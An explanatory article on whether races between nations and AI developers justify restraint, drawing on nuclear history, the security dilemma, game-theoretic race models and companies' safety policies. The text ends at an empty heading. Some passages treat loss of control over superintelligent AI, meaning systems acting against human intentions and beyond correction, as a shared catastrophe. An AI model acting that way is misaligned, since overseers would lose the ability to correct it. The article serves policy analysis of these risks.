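# Do technology races between nations justify restraint? Nuclear weapons, biology and artificial intelligence

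## What is a technology race, and what counts as restraint?

A technology race is a competition in which each side's pace depends on its fear that the other will reach the goal first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the hydrogen bomb and to reach the Moon, and many politicians in Washington think the United States is now racing China in artificial intelligence (AI). Restraint is a state's choice to develop a technology more slowly, in fewer forms or not at all, when it could do more. People have argued about whether races justify restraint for at least as long as nuclear weapons have existed. The argument has also come up in biology, and in 2025 and 2026 it turned to slowing AI. Some people think nations should slow down because a race makes everyone in it reckless. Others think nations lose by slowing down, and that strength keeps the peace.

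### Races and other kinds of competition

Companies often compete without racing in this sense. A carmaker that comes second with a new engine still sells engines. It hurries to make money, not because it expects a rival's first sale to put it out of business.

An arms build-up differs from a technology race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, driven by competition between them. Military AI did not meet that definition in 2021 because spending on it was far too small. A build-up of this kind can also continue indefinitely, since each side can always respond to new ships by building more, whereas a technology race has a finishing point, or at least the competitors believe it does. Ordinary speech blurs the distinction. According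 to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, people often say "arms race" for any contest to be first with a powerful technology.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finishing point. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI knowledge leaks to competitors, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up the others too. Their best example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed others that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage depends on factories and unwritten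 know-how. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a lasting one, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder this.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that this loose one is the least controversial. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, write that the usual argument for racing assumes superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think this would require a jump in capability that was both sudden and big enough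 to break a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress is gradual, other states keep up well enough that no state gains a decisive advantage.

So Arbel and Tokson may be right about the technology and still be describing something that behaves like a race, because people will race if they fear there is a finishing line. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims of a race in critical technologies have often been overblown and costly, above all in the nuclear competition. The article uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not fit the dangers a state faces.

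### The security dilemma

Two countries that both want to be left alone can still frighten each other into a race. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

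A race gets worse when governments misread each other's motives. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Jervis uses this statement to show that a government sure its own arms are harmless will take any objection to them as proof that the objector is hostile.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This depends on cost, meaning whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to cancel a dollar of attack, and on timing, since a state that does better by striking first cannot safely wait to see what its rival does. The second is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. Fortifications are easy to recognise as defensive because they mostly stay where they are, but tanks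 are ambiguous because they can be used either to stop an invasion or to lead one.

When attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, mostly because leaders wrongly believed in the quick offensive. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. When defence has the advantage and everyone can see who is building what, there is hardly a dilemma. Most of history, in his view, falls in between, with weapons that are hard to tell apart but defence somewhat ahead, so careful governments can cope. If attack is ahead but the weapons are easy to tell apart, a peaceful state can at least show that it is peaceful, and it gets some warning when a neighbour is not.

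Nuclear weapons are an odd case in this scheme because nobody can defend against them. But an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return, which Jervis treats as equivalent to a defensive advantage. He finds missiles on submarines more reassuring than missiles on land. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's land-based missiles, but submarine missiles are not much use against submarines, so each side can build them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

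AI looks bad on the second variable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. The experts they survey disagree on the first variable. Some fear that AI could design biological weapons or track down submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts to undermine a nuclear deterrent. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create the dilemma, because each country reads the other's spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spends more itself.

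### Two games

Game theorists reduce the choice to four outcomes, since each of two states either holds back or races. The table shows the payoffs to one state, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (trust dilemma) | 1 |

Suppose each state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 1 from a mutual race, and 0 from holding back while the other races. The kind of game they face then depends on the value of racing alone. If racing alone is worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If racing alone is worth 2, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, and races only for fear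 that it is not. This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit.

Reassurance can work in the trust dilemma but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 3p on average. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. Inspections, or small steps that each side can watch the other take, raise p and can change the decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is one point more than restraint at every value of p. Even a perfectly reassured state would therefore race unless the payoffs changed, for example through a penalty for cheating.

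Even in a trust dilemma, a race is likely if coming second is bad enough. If the payoff for coming second in the table falls from 0 to −3, a state needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Jervis gives the example of a starving hunter, who will grab the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. He interprets the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as a disagreement about how bad coming second would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

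One well-known way to escape the prisoner's dilemma is to play it repeatedly with no fixed end. A player who cheats now then loses cooperation later, and Jervis says the game starts to resemble a stag hunt. But repetition helps much less in a race with a real finishing line, because a winner who can dictate terms doesn't have to worry about a next round.

In practice, a state does not know which game its rival thinks it is playing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can identify each other through costly signals, provided they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested a version of his model in which benign states have trust-dilemma payoffs, hostile states have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, and the two sides meet twice, with less at stake the first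 time. If the first stakes are trivial, a hostile state also cooperates, so that it can betray the other side later. If they are too high, a benign state does not dare to cooperate. Only benign states cooperate when the first stakes are in a range between these levels, and in Kydd's model that range exists however deep the initial distrust.

Laboratory subjects cooperated best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and those who started out distrustful did worse, although on Kydd's account initial distrust should not matter. Both departures from the model give some support to the view that states must always assume the worst, though a laboratory game is very different from a summit.

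Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A race could start a war, end in loss of control, or give whoever runs the winning project enough power to overthrow their own democracy, so each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium think racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In formal race models, whether a race is a trust dilemma depends on how the sides value these outcomes.

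### Forms of restraint

Restraint comes in degrees. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and most real proposals fall somewhere in that range. Pacing, which is near the fast end, means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. A moratorium halts a stated kind of development for a time or until certain conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for one that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Renunciation goes further than a moratorium and means giving up the technology permanently.

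A state can also hold back on some forms of a technology and push ahead on the rest. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Jervis similarly suggested that a state with no wish to attack could skip research into hunting the other side's submarines.

Restraint also varies by who else takes part. Unilateral restraint means holding back alone. Reciprocal restraint means holding back as long as the rival does too, without a signed agreement. Agreed restraint is based on a joint commitment and usually needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. People who object to "restraint" often have only the unilateral kind in mind, and their objection may not apply to the other kinds.

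*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "restraint" in another sense, to mean that a state with a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to impose its will on all others) chooses not to use it against a rival's sovereignty. This restraint comes after the race, but the promise of it matters beforehand because a rival that doubts the promise may attack while it can.

### The two arguments

The case for restraint needs four premises:

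1. Racing raises the risk of a disaster.
2. The disaster would fall on everyone, the winner included.
3. Restraint lowers that risk.
4. The cost of restraint is bearable.

The case against it needs three:

5. The rival will not stop.
6. Coming second is ruinous.
7. Strength deters.

Rendall and colleagues support premise 1 by arguing that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so careless developers have an advantage in a race. The question for premise 1 is why competitors take risks that none of them wants. Premise 2 separates loss of control from an ordinary defeat, and if the shared loss is large enough, even a purely selfish state may gain by holding back. Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because one country's slowdown might only change who builds AGI first. The history of biology, where some researchers slowed down while others could carry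 on, is relevant to premise 3, as are the possible benefits of slowing AI. The drawbacks of slowing AI are relevant to premise 4, as is what happened to states that held back first.

Premise 5 is the premise political arguments rely on most. Vice President Vance has warned that an American pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson report. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered the *Statement on Superintelligence* by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. So premise 5 depends partly on whether the two countries are racing towards the same goal, and partly on whether each could check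 that the other had slowed. The historical test of premise 5 is whether the nuclear races had to be run. Premise 6 depends on what a country gains by being first, and premise 7 on whether deterrence makes a race safe. Jervis gives evidence for both sides of the question about deterrence. Fear and haste helped bring on the war of 1914, but British leaders who had learned that lesson too well then treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

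A government can accept premises 1 and 2 and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build, since 10% is the lower risk. But loss of control would be a disaster for everyone. If China also ran a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of that disaster would be 2% if the United States held back and 10% if it built. Racing because "if we don't, they will" means accepting the higher figure to avoid coming second, and premises 5 and 6 could both be true without settling whether that is justified.

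## Why do competitors take risks that none of them wants?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would speak up for a pause provided that all his rivals were certain to join it. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from this exchange that each company would rather slow down if its rivals did too. Game theorists can explain why such companies race anyway without assuming that anyone is reckless or misinformed.

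### Why the leader cuts corners

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

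A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It measures how much worse it is to come second than first when there is no disaster. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both took full precautions, the leader would win and nothing would go wrong. But the second team could then overtake by lowering its safety to just under 1 − Δ. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the second team.

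Call the leader's safety s. To overtake, the second team must go just below s − Δ, and its payoff is then about s − Δ, because that is the probability that its AI works. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets s(1 − e). So it accepts defeat when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is larger than 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% risk of disaster at enmity 1 and a 40% risk at enmity 0.5. A lead of 0.05 at enmity 1 means a 95% risk. The formula is the same with more than two teams, because the leader only has to worry about the team in second place.

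The winner gains nothing by taking this risk, since it would also have won if everyone had been careful. At enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, full safety on both sides would give the leader a payoff of 1 and the second team 0.5. In equilibrium they get 0.6 and 0.3, so each loses 40% of what it could have had, even though both know the exact odds throughout. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team trims its precautions a little in response to the other, until neither can gain by trimming further.

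### More teams and more information

The average danger of a race depends on how big the leads tend to be. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

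| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

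More surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome, but it knows that doing so would make a win less safe. If it knows that a rival is close behind, it has more reason to cut corners. But more information doesn't always increase the risk. At µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 56% risk, compared with 42% if everything is public.

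Later economists have studied the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. One reason is that a firm ignores the danger it creates for the others. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab counts only its own share of the added danger, a third if there are three labs, but keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier.

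Gan separates this neglect of others from the contest for the commercial prize. In illustrative scenarios, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These shares depend on assumed numbers, and each is an average over the two orders in which one can remove the two causes. But they suggest that persuading labs to consider the danger to others would leave much of the problem in place.

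### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model for two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

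where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time when m is 1, 86% when m is 6, and almost always when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or panic if they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the effect of panic is larger only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own. The warning against information therefore applies mainly to races that small leads decide.

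Emery-Xu and colleagues see this shift in the making of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to speed it up. The sequence fits the model, but open publication is a poor measure of safety, and the United States had entered the war by then, which would have hurried the project at any level of decisiveness.

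They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If both contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1 and neither knows its capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when the danger is low enough that each would have chosen full safety in the winner-only case.

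### Slowing down together

In these models each side chooses its precautions once. Real competitors can watch each other and change course, which gives them a way to cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can vary how fast they advance their capabilities, while safety research progresses independently at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

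What the firms do depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, both firms race, and both profit more than if they had both slowed down. They want this risk, but people outside the firms may not, since the firms' profits don't reflect those people's losses. If the risk is very high, slowing down for a while is more profitable for a firm even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both can't last. At levels in between, the situation is stable whether both race or both slow down, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

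One of their numerical examples falls in the middle range. When two firms are tied, mutual pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, relative to its initial profits, and mutual racing is worth 0.345, so both would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. This trust dilemma is the range where competitors take risks that none of them wants.

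Pacing holds in this range because each firm expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing, but this deters cheating only if the other firm would notice. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of progress late. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay and keep it after its rival finds out. With a constant risk and otherwise the same numbers as in the example, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives cheating a value of 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing is worth 0.40, so cheating becomes the better choice once the delay is long enough. At very high risk, firms keep pacing however long the delay is, because each is afraid to speed up whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research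 group METR, track their internal progress.

This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two results are about different kinds of information. Knowing how close a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, while knowing whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain lets the team punish cheating. The one-off race that Armstrong and colleagues model doesn't include a bargain.

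Even with good information about each other, competitors may keep racing if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can't restart once they stop and remain in danger until both have stopped. If each sees at once what the other does, they stop at or before a definite point. If news travels slowly, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. With very slow news, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news usually helps, but it also makes waiting for the other side more attractive. When firms are moderately unsure whether a rival would ever stop, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though a larger improvement can restore it.

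### What people did in a laboratory race

People don't always behave as equilibrium models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, 338 of whom are included in the main analysis. Each person played one of two companies in a technology race. In every round, the players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied.

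Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out the player's earnings. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong even at 90%. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would run a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise win the whole prize, and could expect about 99 units. But if both always chose Unsafe, each could expect less than half of what they would get by always choosing Safe.

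Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe, but they found no sign of that.

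The results that support the theory came from unplanned analyses. In the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which fits the ratchet. But reckless players may have happened to be paired with each other. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the estimate fell by more than half and was only borderline significant (p = 0.057).

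The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In one version of the main regressions, players who were behind took more risks, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a simpler version without interactions between the variables, the estimate had the opposite sign. The experiment does show that ordinary people keep taking large risks in a race, and that raising the risk from 60% to 90% didn't make them noticeably more careful. It doesn't test how people respond to the risk of a shared disaster, because each player's setback hurt only that player.

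### Rivals in companies' safety policies

AI companies have made their own safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

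These conditions make the clause less dangerous than the ratchet. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety because of what the second team might do, whereas OpenAI has to wait until a rival has released something. If every company followed this rule, none would be the first to lower its standard. But a single careless developer could lower the standard for all of them, since each would only have to stay a little safer than the worst.

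Anthropic went further in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

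Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, gives the reasoning in full. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. So Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises reciprocal restraint, following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

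The gap between the two lists is large in places. Under the industry list, a developer of AI that could automate AI research should make a strong case that even thieves backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and tests of its models and safeguards.

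In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defending the change writes that the company always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. If so, the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, has not yet arisen. It loosened its promise because of what rivals might do, much like the leader in the model. None of this proves that competition has made any particular system less safe, and a company that wanted to move fast anyway could use its rivals as an excuse. But the policies show that two leading developers think unconditional promises would put them at too great a disadvantage.

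A careful company that slows down first may also achieve less than it hopes. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all the labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. This improves the industry's safety much less than a rule that binds everyone would.

### Does safety really cost speed?

Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues build it into the score, c − s (capability minus safety), and Fernández Domingos and Han build it into the number of steps. In Gan's model, safety research, capability research and serving paying customers all require the same chips.

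A common reply is that a company that neglects safety should lose the race, because customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from a rival's experiments, although they rush if being first is valuable enough.

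How much the reply helps depends on how much extra safety lowers a team's score. Suppose each unit of safety lowers the score by k units, so that the score is c − ks. The same derivation as before then gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(ke). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 70% to 40%, just as halving the enmity did. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, the second team can't overtake by cutting it, and the problem disappears.

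But companies will already take every precaution that pays for itself, such as making an assistant follow instructions. The race affects the other precautions, for which k is positive by definition. Anthropic's industry-wide list includes measures that are harder to justify to a customer, such as security that can withstand the best-resourced governments, or internal controls that can stop the company's own chief executive from misusing a model. Filters against weapons-related requests can interfere with legitimate work, which is presumably why Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. A company could skip measures like these and still have a product that works well until someone steals or misuses it.

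## When does a state gain by holding back?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a disaster is never worse for a team than defeat by its bitterest enemy. The usual argument for national racing relies on a similar assumption. The American Enterprise Institute warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and if defeat is the worst outcome, racing can seem right whatever a rival does. Roussel and colleagues allow loss of control to be worse than defeat, and calculate how much worse it has to be before a purely selfish state prefers to hold back.

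### A catastrophe worse than defeat

Each of two states chooses once, either to race or to pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. The model has five quantities:

- The lead, Δ, is how far the stronger state is ahead. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of a catastrophe, C, uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1.
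- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck there is in the race. In the formula it is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' "decisiveness".
- Safety, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. When W is 1 and C is 0, a safe defeat and a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the state considers them equally bad. Katzke and Futerman give the American government these preferences in their numerical example. They also quote the physicist Arthur Compton, whose view was near the other extreme. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

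If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in lead. The expected utility of state i, playing against state j, is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

The first bracket is the value of winning with i's own level of safety, and the second is the value of losing to a rival with safety level sⱼ. Setting the utility of pausing equal to the utility of racing gives the value of C at which a state switches. Write b for 0.15/σ, and q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state should pause

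- against a rival that pauses, if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1;
- against a rival that races, if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × q − 1.

For the leader q is 1 − P, and for the follower it is P, so there are four thresholds in all.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little luck in the race (σ = 0.1). The formulas then give one state these chances:

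| | Safe win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 12.3 points. Racing is therefore worthwhile if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points but the chance of a catastrophe by only 2.7 points, because the reckless rival will probably win. In that case, a state should pause only if C is above about 8.9.

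So at parity both states race if C is below 1.6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, in which each state pauses only if it is sure enough that its rival will pause too. The confidence it needs falls quickly as C rises, from 79% at a C of 2 to 31% at 4 and 3% at 8.

### Holding back from strength

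Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader still wins 62% of the time. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of a safe victory by 12.6 percentage points and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. The leader should therefore pause if C is above about 1.35, even though it knows the follower is racing.

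The follower's position is very different. If both pause, it has a 12% chance of winning. Racing against a paused leader raises that to 38%, and the follower finds this worthwhile until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between 1.35 and 3.6 "Subversion", because the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution. This table shows how the ranges of C change with the lead:

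| Lead | Both race | Trust decides | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

People often say that a country should build a lead and then use it to work on safety. The model partly supports this, since a state with a comfortable lead is the most likely source of a catastrophe and can remove most of the danger by itself. The model also supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that the United States should make unilateral efforts at AI safety as well as cooperative ones. With a lead of only 0.1, however, both states race over a wider range of C than they do at parity, because the follower has less to lose by racing.

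A very large lead doesn't remove the follower's temptation to race either. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses at any C above zero, but the follower races until C is about 3.9. A follower with almost no chance of winning races until C is about 4.2, because racing multiplies that chance more than fourfold and adds little risk of a catastrophe, since the follower will probably lose anyway. It is less clear how strongly real followers feel this temptation, because the online experiment run by Fernández Domingos and Han gave only weak evidence that falling behind makes people more reckless.

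### How firm are the thresholds?

Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a state that races alone from parity raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 68%, instead of 82%. The parity thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Here σ measures how often the weaker side gets lucky. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins.

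The thresholds also fall when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. With W at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. If its argument is correct, W is below 1.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers put at least a 10% chance on outcomes that bad. If racing carried a 5% risk, the parity thresholds would be about 2.9 and 5.2. The first is higher than at 15% because racing is safer, and the second is lower because the model assumes that a state gains speed only by giving up safety, so a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

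### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

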